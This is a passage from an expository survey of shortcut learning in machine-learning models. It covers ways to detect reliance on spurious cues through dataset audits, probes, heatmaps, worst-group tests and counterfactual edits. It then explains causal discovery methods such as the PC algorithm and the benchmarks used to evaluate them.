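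In one experiment, a linear model with 300 inputs was trained on 1,000 examples. One input was a stable feature that always equalled the label, +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut that had the right sign 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on a test set in which the shortcut had the right sign only 10% of the time, and about 30% on new examples where the shortcut had the wrong sign.

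When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on this loss drives it towards the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Using the stable feature alone requires a weight of 1. The shortcut achieves the same margin with a weight of 0.1 because its values are ten times as large, but it misclassifies about 100 training examples.

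The model can use the noise inputs to correct the examples where the shortcut fails. Each example has its own random pattern across these inputs, and weights that line up with the pattern raise that example's margin. This gain grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the disturbance to other examples grows only with the square root of that number. With enough noise inputs, small weights can therefore correct a few exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the shortcut is large enough and the exceptions are few compared with the noise inputs.

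More data can help here, unlike in Coloured MNIST. If the number of noise inputs stays fixed as the data grows, the model eventually has too many exceptions to fit using noise and needs the stable feature to classify them all correctly. Changing the training objective can also help. Puli and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model with equal margins on all examples must rely only on the stable feature. In their image and language experiments, loss functions that favour equal margins reduced shortcut learning.

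### Optimisers, architectures and layers

Simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a faster optimiser that developers have used for recent language models. In the experiments, SGD learned features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learned them together.

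In one experiment comparing the optimisers SGD and Muon, researchers added a pixel to each MNIST image at a position that gave away the digit, then tested the networks on images without the pixel. When the pixel was dim, the digit's shape was the stronger feature, and SGD, which has the stronger simplicity bias, did better than Muon at each network's best point in training. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. Simplicity bias therefore protects against weak shortcuts and increases reliance on strong ones, which revises earlier claims that it always hurts when there are spurious features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that another optimiser, SAM, has less simplicity bias than gradient descent on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and partly credits this for SAM's better generalisation.

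Architecture also matters. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that when inputs are noisy, simplicity bias can trap transformers but does not trap LSTMs, an older type of network.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated which layers are responsible for shortcuts. They took four types of image network pretrained on ImageNet and divided each into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on images with a shortcut and the rest on matching images without it. The shortcuts were a small digit in the corner of a photograph, the background behind a bird, and gender in CelebA. Training one network on images with the digit raised its error rate on clean images from 4.3% to 25.3%.

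No single block was responsible for the increase in error. Training only the final block on shortcut images caused less than 1% of the full increase for the digit and the background, and up to 18% for gender. The final block therefore does little harm unless earlier blocks have made the shortcut prominent. Training all the earlier blocks on shortcut images and only the final block on clean ones removed between 67% and 88% of the added error, so the earlier blocks must have kept much of the information about the real object.

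Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier blocks mostly encode the shortcut and later ones mostly discard the useful features. Networks tended to encode the digit shortcut in earlier blocks than the gender shortcut, which suggests that no single layer is the right place to intervene in every model.

### Larger models and broader pretraining

Early evidence suggested that larger models could make the problem worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA photographs, giving extra weight to rare combinations of hair colour and gender. Worst-group error, the error rate for the combination where the network did worst, was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training photograph, even though average error fell.

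Their explanation is that a small network cannot memorise the blond men, so the extra weight on them pushes it to learn hair colour. A large network can use gender and memorise the exceptions. But in simulations with groups of equal size, larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones, so size is not harmful in itself. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on CelebA's worst group. The linear model of Puli and colleagues shows that a model can memorise exceptions without having more parameters than training examples.

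Size seems to make less difference in language models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, a family of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three sizes learned accidental patterns in that data, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model overfitted most consistently, but the paper finds no clear trend with size.

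*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that ensembles of small language models outperform larger single models on data from outside the training distribution. But the ensembles may still rely on shortcuts. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, ensembles still relied only on the simplest feature, and extra training objectives meant to make the language models learn different features did not seem to help.

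Broader pretraining, the general training that comes before a model learns a specific task, has clearer benefits. *Facts in Stats* (2025) compares language models trained on low- and high-diversity data. After low-diversity training, retraining the output layer on diverse data did not fix the model, because the earlier layers had not learned the necessary features. After high-diversity training, the model did well even when the output layer learned only from low-diversity data, but further training of the whole model on such data damaged the good features.

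Pretraining on images also helps, but only partly. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares an ordinary classifier with a generative one, which models what images of each class look like rather than just the boundary between classes. In a preliminary test on CelebA, pretraining on 1.2 million extra labelled images improved the ordinary classifier but did not significantly close the gap with a generative classifier trained from scratch.

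Large pretrained models still relied on spurious correlations in 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 spurious patterns to test 15 models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of some patterns helped the models with patterns they had not seen, but reduced the models' overall performance.

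Longer reasoning does not reliably stop models from using spurious features. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models to predict grades from a mixture of useful and spurious features, without worked examples. When made to reason for longer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 became less accurate, while Qwen3-32B improved. The paper attributes the losses to models shifting their attention away from features they had sensibly judged important at first.

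## How to show that a trained model relies on a shortcut

A high score on ordinary test data doesn't show that a model has avoided a shortcut, because the shortcut usually works on those data too. The main kinds of evidence researchers look for instead are, from weakest to strongest, a correlation in the dataset, information decoded from the model's internal state, a heatmap of the parts of the input that influenced the output, lower accuracy where the shortcut is absent or reversed, and a change in the output after someone edits only the suspected cue.

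### Auditing the dataset

A correlation between a cue and the label makes a shortcut possible, but a model may not use the cue. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava searched for surface patterns in RewardBench2, a set of answers for testing reward models. Among its safety questions, apologetic refusals correlated strongly with which answer people preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. They did not test any reward model on this pattern, so the finding describes only the data.

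Researchers can audit a dataset for such cues before anyone trains a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, an auditing tool developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The tool scores each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as a patient's age or the year an image was taken, on utility and detectability.

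Utility is how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y. G-AUDIT measures it by their mutual information, with an adjustment for the number of categories:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. Detectability is how well a model could infer the attribute from the input. It matters because a diagnostic model usually receives the image without the accompanying records. G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the input, then measures the mutual information between that model's predictions and the attribute's true values on held-out examples.

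The right way to measure an attribute's detectability depends on whether the label affects the input or the input affects the label. If a disease affects the image, a model might infer a patient's age by recognising a disease that is common at that age. To limit this, G-AUDIT trains separate age predictors on images with and without the disease. If the input affects the label instead, the label may be a collider, meaning that both the input and the attribute affect it. Splitting the data by label could then create a correlation between the input and the attribute, so G-AUDIT doesn't split it.

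Drenkow and colleagues audited a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, which they sorted into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

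An image's height has no effect on cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The researchers had resized all the images to the same size before the audit, yet the predictor could still infer their original height. The images must therefore contain other traces of their source.

To estimate how much damage such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how well it predicted malignancy. They trained a model on the marked images and tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong answer. When the mark had predicted malignancy in training about as well as the real attributes did, the model's AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This drop is close to a worst case, because the mark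 was easy to see and was misleading in every test image.

*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method for medical images, provides some evidence that the scores predict what models do. It compared them with results from hundreds of trained models and found that the scores reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased the models.

An audit can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate predictor, because both can have high utility and detectability. In intensive care records, for example, ventilator use is easy to detect, but it may reflect how ill a patient is. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether a model should use it.

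An audit also covers only the attributes that someone recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a dataset that combined photographs from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. Rulers often appeared in the cancer clinic's photographs because doctors use them to track tumour growth. An audit could flag the clinic, but it would not identify the ruler unless someone had recorded which photographs contained one.

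### Decoding information from the model

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's internal activations. To build probes, Drenkow and colleagues took a network trained to recognise malignant lesions, replaced its final layer, and trained only the new layer to predict an attribute. The probe for year of collection had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The probe for sex scored 0.77, although sex was almost unrelated to malignancy in these data.

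A model may encode a feature without using it. Suppose a network's final layer receives two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and computes its output as

output = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

If h₂ records which camera took the photograph, a probe can identify the camera perfectly. But changing h₂ doesn't affect the model's output, because h₂ has a weight of zero. The probe learns its own weights, so its success shows only that the information is available. A model can also fail to use information that would be useful, as happened with information about the real object in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments.

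Even if the model uses the feature, the feature may be relevant to the task. Drenkow and colleagues note that information about an attribute can be relevant even when the dataset is balanced. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since the network may store it in a more complicated form that the probe misses. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the network and observe the output. Some methods for removing shortcuts also do this.

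### Heatmaps

A heatmap marks the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. It can expose a difference between equally accurate models, as it did in a study by Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) reports that they compared two neural networks that estimated the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy. The input was a diffractogram, a record of how the material scatters X-rays.

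Researchers started with two networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained one of them further on simulated diffractograms. They then fine-tuned both on the same 250 experimental diffractograms. The networks achieved similarly high accuracy, but attention maps (a type of heatmap) and robustness tests showed that the one trained without simulated data relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on Bragg reflections, the parts of the diffractogram determined by the crystal structure.

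A heatmap shows where the influential information is, but not what it is. In Coloured MNIST, for example, the colour and shape of a digit occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap could highlight the digit whether the network used its colour or its shape. Cues spread across an image, such as noise or overall brightness, may not produce a recognisable region.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, make the interpretation of heatmaps less subjective by comparing them across three networks. The first is the network under audit. The second predicts the suspected attribute, such as a person's gender. The third is a reference network that performs the original task but was trained on data approximately balanced for that attribute. The researchers divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by their importance to each network.

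Let u, v and w be the rankings for the audited, attribute and reference networks. The researchers use linear regression to remove from u and v whatever w can predict, and then correlate what is left:

shortcut score = corr(u − û(w), v − v̂(w))

Here û(w) and v̂(w) are the regression's predictions. A high score means that the audited network depends on some of the same regions as the attribute network, beyond what the reference network's map would predict. A square can also raise the score if it is less important to both networks than predicted, so a square can contribute a lot even when neither network relies on it.

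Achara and colleagues then grouped images with similar maps, because an average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in only some images. The groups had different error rates, which can help an auditor choose images to inspect. An auditor must already suspect an attribute to use the method, and a correlation between maps doesn't prove that the attribute affects the output. The researchers therefore also masked parts of the images. Masking the regions that the method linked to the task substantially reduced accuracy, so the network relied on something in those regions. But masking removes everything in a region, so it can't show which property the network used.

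### Testing where the shortcut fails

If a model relies on a shortcut, its accuracy should fall when the shortcut disappears or points to the wrong label. Researchers often measure worst-group accuracy because low accuracy on one combination of label and shortcut can reveal this reliance. In medicine, they usually test the model on data from another hospital.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained one network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1% did. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

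The hospital was a strong cue, since ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays, and its heatmaps highlighted features such as the metal markers that technicians place in the frame.

The fall in accuracy at Indiana could have had other causes, such as different equipment or patients. Zech and colleagues therefore resampled the training data to change only the rate of pneumonia at each source. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better than one trained on equal rates on new X-rays from those sources, but not on X-rays from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used differences between the hospitals. It doesn't show that the metal markers affected its diagnoses of pneumonia, because the heatmaps of the markers came from the network that identified hospitals.

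A similar problem arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers often took X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. Anything that identified the source also identified the label. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that networks trained on such data appeared accurate but did much worse at new hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted text markers and other areas outside the lungs. Drenkow and colleagues point out that researchers found cases like this through manual inspection, whereas an audit could flag the risk before training.

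A better-controlled test compares one model's results with and without the cue. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained networks to tell apart short recordings of applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound they chose a cue that naturally accompanies it, such as laughter for applause. One network learned from applause recordings that all contained laughter, and another from applause recordings without it. The recordings of the other four sounds were the same for both networks and contained no laughter.

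The researchers then tested both networks on target recordings with and without the cue. Each score below is the average of the percentage of target recordings that the network recognised and the percentage of other recordings that it correctly rejected.

| Target sound and cue | Trained with cue: score with cue → without | Trained without cue: score with cue → without |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3 → 86.8 | 80.1 → 89.9 |
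| Bird, wind | 88.9 → 71.3 | 84.5 → 76.2 |
| Car, male speech | 89.7 → 76.7 | 81.3 → 80.7 |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7 → 57.9 | 82.9 → 82.9 |
| Dog, clock | 79.1 → 79.7 | 82.1 → 85.6 |

Removing the cue caused a statistically significant fall for every network trained with it except those for dogs and clocks. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the other four networks learned the shortcut.

The networks trained without the cue help show how much of each fall comes from the shortcut. For liquids, the network trained without speech did equally well on both sets of recordings, so the other network's fall of almost 27 points is hard to explain without a shortcut. The evidence for birds is weaker because the network trained without wind also scored about 8 points lower on recordings without wind. Those recordings may be harder, which could account for almost half of the 17.6-point fall in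 the network trained with wind. The test sets had only about 50 recordings of each sound, and most scores have a margin of error of 6 or 7 points.

### Editing only the cue

When a test compares different examples, something other than the cue could always have caused the change in the model's output. The Jerusalem Post describes a skin-cancer model that learned to associate doctors' pen marks with malignancy and produced 40% more false positives on images with such marks. If the marked and unmarked images showed different lesions, doctors might have marked the more suspicious-looking ones, and the lesions' appearance could explain the extra false positives. Comparing images of the same lesion with and without the mark rules out this explanation.

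An edit like this is an intervention on the model's input. If only the cue changes and the output changes with it, the cue affected the output. The difficulty is to change nothing else, especially in language, where removing a word can alter the meaning or make the sentence unusual. The UNMASK pipeline of Ravuru and Srivastava includes checks for this. For language inference, it has these steps:

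1. A language model reads batches of sentence pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes a line of code to detect each one, such as code that checks the second sentence for "not" or "never".
2. Language models check and repair the code, and the pipeline merges patterns that are nearly the same. This reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. A statistical test finds patterns that correlate with a label, and a second test checks each correlation on separate data. The pipeline discards patterns that are too common or predict the label too poorly, then selects the ten that score best.
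4. The pipeline looks at examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, such as a second sentence that contains "not" without contradicting the first. If the model relies on the pattern, it should still predict the usual label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o, a language model, removes the pattern with as few changes as possible. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label is still the same. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on its earlier attempts.
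6. The pipeline compares the model's probability for the usual label before and after the edit. It concludes that the model uses the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

All ten patterns passed step 4 for both BERT and RoBERTa, but one failed step 6 for BERT and four failed it for RoBERTa. A researcher who stopped at step 4 would have concluded that RoBERTa used all ten. RoBERTa made more of the expected errors when three of these four patterns were present, but removing them changed its probabilities by less than 3 points, so some other property of the sentences may have caused the errors.

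The pattern that pairs words like "always" with words like "never" failed the test for both models. But removing it produced an average fall of 7.4 points, almost as large as the 7.9 points for negation in the second sentence, which passed. The pattern must therefore have failed on statistical significance rather than size. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there were few examples to edit, and a model may still rely on it.

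Word overlap had the largest effect. When the two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the predicted probability that the second followed from the first by an average of 15 points. Removing the overlap may require replacing many of the words in a sentence, so some of the fall could come from unfamiliar wording. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can't hold every other property of a sentence fixed.

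They also checked 100 accepted edits and found that six had changed the correct label, so a model should change its answer in those cases. If all six changed the probability by the full 100 points, they would account for 6 points of the average fall. The effects of word overlap ranged from 11 to 15 points across three versions of the pattern, which is too large for these edits alone to explain. Some of the smaller effects, at just under 7 points, are only slightly above the 6 points that the edits could explain.

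Removing several patterns at once can also change the conclusion about one of them. In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, removing interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 24 points. Removing only the interjections had no statistically significant effect.

An edit can show that a model uses a cue, but not that the model should ignore it. In the same comments, derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. UNMASK lists these words as spurious, but an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. Religious terms also had a large effect, and the case for calling them spurious is clearer, since mentioning a religion does not make a comment abusive.

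### Naming an unknown shortcut

UNMASK starts with patterns in the data and then tests whether a model uses them. It can find only patterns that a line of code can detect, which excludes most differences of topic or style. The audio pipeline of Bolaños and colleagues instead starts with the parts of a recording that influenced the model and then tries to name what they contain.

The pipeline divides each recording into tenth-of-a-second segments, silences different combinations of them, and estimates how much each segment matters from the changes in the classifier's output. It keeps the most important 10% of the recording, silences the rest, and uses six audio-language models to describe what remains. For each sound, a language model then summarises the descriptions of 30 recordings as five recurring concepts. The pipeline accepts a concept if at least three of the six audio models support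 it.

The pipeline clearly identified the shortcut in three of the four networks that had learned one: "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquids. In the fourth, the shortcut for birds was wind, but the pipeline reported only a "continuous sound". One of the six audio models, Audio Flamingo Next, found all four shortcuts on its own, so requiring agreement between models can also discard a correct answer.

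The pipeline did not falsely report any of the five chosen cues. It did not report clocks for the network that had not learned to use them, or any cue for the networks trained without it. But for the applause network trained without laughter, it also reported "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to audio models misclassifying applause, and "beep" to music that the pipeline had cut off abruptly. The crowd noise was real, since 21 of the 30 recordings had labels related to crowds. The scoring did not penalise these extra concepts, because a network trained without the cue counted as a success if the reported concepts included the target sound.

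A person therefore still has to decide which of the reported concepts are plausible shortcuts. Silencing a segment also removes every sound in it, so the pipeline, unlike UNMASK, doesn't test a named concept separately. To check whether the classifier uses laughter, researchers could add laughter to recordings of other sounds and see whether the classifier then predicts applause.

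## What causal structure can be learned from data

Editing a cue can show that a model uses it, but not whether the cue causes the label in the world. Answering that question requires a causal graph, which usually comes from a subject expert. Causal discovery methods try to learn the graph from data instead.

### Graphs that fit the same data

Suppose X, Z and Y can each be 0 or 1, and the true graph is X → Z → Y. X is a fair coin toss, Z equals X 90% of the time, and Y equals Z 80% of the time. X and Y correlate, but they are independent among cases with the same Z.

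Different causal graphs can produce the same data. Suppose X is a coin toss, Z equals X 90% of the time, and Y equals Z 80% of the time (X → Z → Y). The data would be the same if both arrows were reversed, so that Y is the coin toss, Z equals Y 80% of the time, and X equals Z 90% of the time. They would also be the same if Z were the coin toss, with X equal to Z 90% of the time and Y equal to Z 80% of the time. In all three cases, the probability of a combination of values is one half, times 0.9 if X equals Z (0.1 if not), times 0.8 if Y equals Z (0.2 if not). No amount of observational data can distinguish these graphs, although they imply different effects of interventions.

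| Graph | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1) after do(X=1) | P(X=1) after do(Z=1) | P(Y=1) after do(Z=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| X ← Z ← Y | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The problem doesn't depend on these numbers. Whenever X and Y are independent given Z, the rules of probability allow one factorisation of the joint distribution for each graph:

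P(x) P(z | x) P(y | z) = P(y) P(z | y) P(x | z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z)

In the collider X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent overall but become dependent given Z, so data can distinguish it from the other three.

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. They have edges between the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two causes have no edge between them (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012, *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*). Researchers draw the whole equivalence class as a single graph, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain line where its direction varies.

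This limit is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost all structural causal models, data at one of Pearl's three levels cannot answer all questions at the next level. The exceptions have probability zero under any smooth distribution over models. Causal discovery methods therefore need further assumptions.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the oldest methods for finding an equivalence class. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* illustrates it with four variables, which could be rain (X), a sprinkler on a timer (Y), a wet lawn (Z) and muddy shoes (W). Rain and the sprinkler both wet the lawn, and the wet lawn makes shoes muddy, so the true graph is X → Z ← Y with Z → W. The algorithm receives only daily records of the four variables.

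1. Start with an undirected edge between every pair, which makes six edges.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so X – Y goes.
3. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent given a third. Once we know whether the lawn is wet, neither rain nor the sprinkler helps predict muddy shoes, so X – W and Y – W go. Tests that condition on more variables remove nothing else, which leaves X – Z, Y – Z and Z – W.
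4. Find the colliders. X and Y have no edge between them but share the neighbour Z. They were independent without conditioning on Z, so Z must be a collider: X → Z ← Y.
5. Propagate the directions. If the last edge were W → Z, then Z would also be a collider between X and W. But X and W became independent only given Z, which rules this out. The edge must be Z → W.

In this example, the algorithm finds the direction of every edge. But suppose the sprinkler had a sensor that switched it off when it rained. Rain and the sprinkler would then be dependent, so the algorithm would keep the edge X – Y, and Z would no longer form a v-structure with them. The algorithm would leave all four remaining edges undirected. Eight graphs would fit the data, including some in which muddy shoes make the lawn wet.

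### When the assumptions fail

With enough data, the PC algorithm finds the right equivalence class if the true graph has no cycles, no two variables have a hidden common cause, the independences in the data match the graph, and the tests detect them correctly.

A hidden common cause can produce a false arrow. Suppose exercise affects blood pressure, and an unrecorded gene affects both blood pressure and hair loss. Exercise and hair loss are independent, but both correlate with blood pressure. This is the pattern of a collider, so the algorithm would draw an arrow from hair loss to blood pressure. Variants such as the FCI algorithm allow for hidden common causes but leave more of the graph undetermined.

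Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences except those that d-separation implies. It fails when two causal paths cancel. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points directly but also causes 4 kg of weight gain, and each kilogram raises blood pressure by 1 point. The drug's total effect is −4 + 4 × 1 = 0, so with linear effects and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the drug and blood pressure are independent. The PC algorithm would remove the edge between them and then treat weight as a collider, so its output would contain an arrow from blood pressure to weight, the reverse of the true direction.

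Faithfulness can also fail even when no paths cancel. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses "exclusive or" relations, in which an effect occurs when exactly one of two causes is present. If both causes are fair coin tosses, no two of the three variables correlate, and the algorithm removes every edge. Eisenstein's four sentences about pizza have this structure, because the label depends on two words but correlates with neither.

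With limited data, a test can't distinguish a very weak correlation from none, so paths that nearly cancel cause the same errors as paths that cancel exactly. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, is therefore not enough, as Uhler and colleagues show. They studied linear models with Gaussian noise and random effect sizes, and counted how often variables that should correlate had a correlation below a small threshold. Such cases were surprisingly common, even with a threshold of 0.01 in graphs of only 10 variables with about two neighbours each. Detecting a correlation that small takes roughly 40,000 observations.

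Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that researchers prefer faithfulness by convention. A similar assumption requires zero partial correlations, rather than independences, to match the graph. Neither assumption implies the other, both are untestable, and either one is enough to identify the equivalence class.

An error in one test can also affect the rest of the graph. If rain is rare, a test may miss its correlation with the wet lawn. The PC algorithm then removes the edge X – Z, which leaves no collider. The edges Y – Z and Z – W remain, but the algorithm can no longer determine their directions.

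### What adds information

Assuming a restricted form for the equations can identify causal directions that independence tests can't. Suppose X and a noise term N are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. Predicting Y from X with a straight line leaves the error N, which is independent of X. The best line for predicting X from Y is Y/2, which leaves the error (X − N)/2. This error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Because the error depends on Y, the data don't fit a linear model in which Y causes X with independent noise.

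If X and N were Gaussian, the errors would be independent in both directions and this clue would disappear. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) lists several conditions that make the whole graph identifiable when there are no hidden common causes. One is linear equations with non-Gaussian noise, which the LiNGAM method uses. Another is strictly nonlinear equations with additive noise. A third is linear equations with Gaussian noise terms whose variances are equal or known, though changing a variable's unit of measurement can break this condition.

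In practice, methods based on such restrictions are only modestly better than guessing. The Tübingen benchmark consists of pairs of real-world variables, and the task is to identify which variable in each pair is the cause. *FoundCause* (2026) reports that three methods designed for pairs were right between 59% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them reached 70% accuracy under the benchmark's own weighting of the pairs.

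Knowing the time order is more useful. In the garden with the rain sensor, the order is rain, sprinkler, wet lawn, muddy shoes, which leaves only one of the eight graphs. Uhler and colleagues point out that a known order also removes the problem with faithfulness. An analyst then only has to test whether each earlier variable helps predict a later one after adjusting for the other variables that precede the later one. Hidden common causes remain a problem even when the order is known.

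Experiments can distinguish graphs that observation can't. In the coin-toss example, setting Z distinguishes all three graphs, because it changes only Y in X → Z → Y, only X in X ← Z ← Y, and both in X ← Z → Y. Setting X distinguishes X → Z → Y from the other two graphs, but not those two from each other.

In a natural experiment, something close to chance decides who receives a treatment. If every applicant with at least 70 points gets a scholarship, analysts can compare students just above and just below the cut-off, who are otherwise similar. Such designs can estimate a single effect even when the rest of the causal graph is unknown. Researchers can also compare data from several environments, as invariant causal prediction does, or ask language models to suggest causes from the variables' names.

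### Simulated benchmarks

Researchers rarely know the true causal graph of a real system, so they mostly test discovery methods on simulated data. Reisach and colleagues showed that the variances in simulated data can reveal the causal order. In a typical linear simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, so variance tends to increase from causes to effects. In a chain A → B → C where A has variance 1 and each later variable equals the one before it plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3.

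This makes possible a very simple method that sorts the variables by variance, treats each as a possible cause of those with higher variance, and uses regression to decide which arrows to keep. It matched the best methods of the time on common benchmarks. Reisach and colleagues also introduced varsortability, the share of directed paths whose end variable has a higher variance than their start variable. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulated linear graphs and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

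Real variables have no natural scale. Recording A in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and would put it last in the order by variance. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every simulated variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and other prominent methods that had done very well no longer recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class. Rescaling does not fully solve the problem, because the correlations between variables still contain a pattern that a method can exploit.

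A developer could also make either of two methods look better by choosing the test graphs. Kugler and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, with FLOP, which aims to find only the equivalence class, on 50-variable data that met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. FLOP still came closer to the true graph when the graphs were random, because random graphs mostly belong to small equivalence classes, and knowing the class then leaves few edge directions to guess. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains without colliders, where 50 graphs fit the same independences.

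### Results on real data

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for learning causal structure on simulated systems and 13 real datasets. Each method was scored by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method reports, and has a maximum of 1. On the real datasets, the best method scored 0.39 from observational data. On the seven datasets that included interventions, the best score was 0.46.

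The method with the highest F1 scores on observational data from each of the three families of simulated systems (0.52 to 0.63) scored only 0.21 on the real datasets. It is a neural network pretrained to infer graphs from data, and Li and colleagues warn that such networks may do well in simulation partly because the test systems resemble their training data.

On the same 13 datasets, *TabCausal* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.18 for the PC algorithm and 0.13 for LiNGAM. A control that puts the variables in random order and regresses each on its predecessors scored 0.24. F1 somewhat favors the control because it outputs many arrows. Its graphs needed about 60 changes on average to match the reference graphs, compared with 29 for PC and 24 for LiNGAM. The reference graphs may contain mistakes, because they come from experts or earlier experiments and nobody has verified them independently.

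Gene regulation is a good test for methods that use interventions, because biologists can switch off one gene at a time with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and measure the activity of the others. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) found that methods using such interventions did better in simulations than methods using only observational data, but no better on real cells.

*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) compared six methods on simulated genes and on melanoma cells. The simplest, Mean Difference, measures how much each gene's average activity changes when another gene is switched off. In a simulation with 10 genes and no measurement noise, two of the more sophisticated methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a variant of F1, while Mean Difference scored 0.80. With 40 genes and realistic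 measurement noise, Mean Difference did best.

Mean Difference also tended to score highest on the melanoma cells. When the researchers used all 221 genes, no two methods' networks shared more than 4.8% of their combined edges, so most of the networks must have been largely wrong. The true network is unknown, and several of the scores measure changes in gene activity, which favours a method that looks only at those changes. Mean Difference also can't separate direct effects from indirect ones. Its success shows that the experiments contained useful information, but not that it found the right graph.

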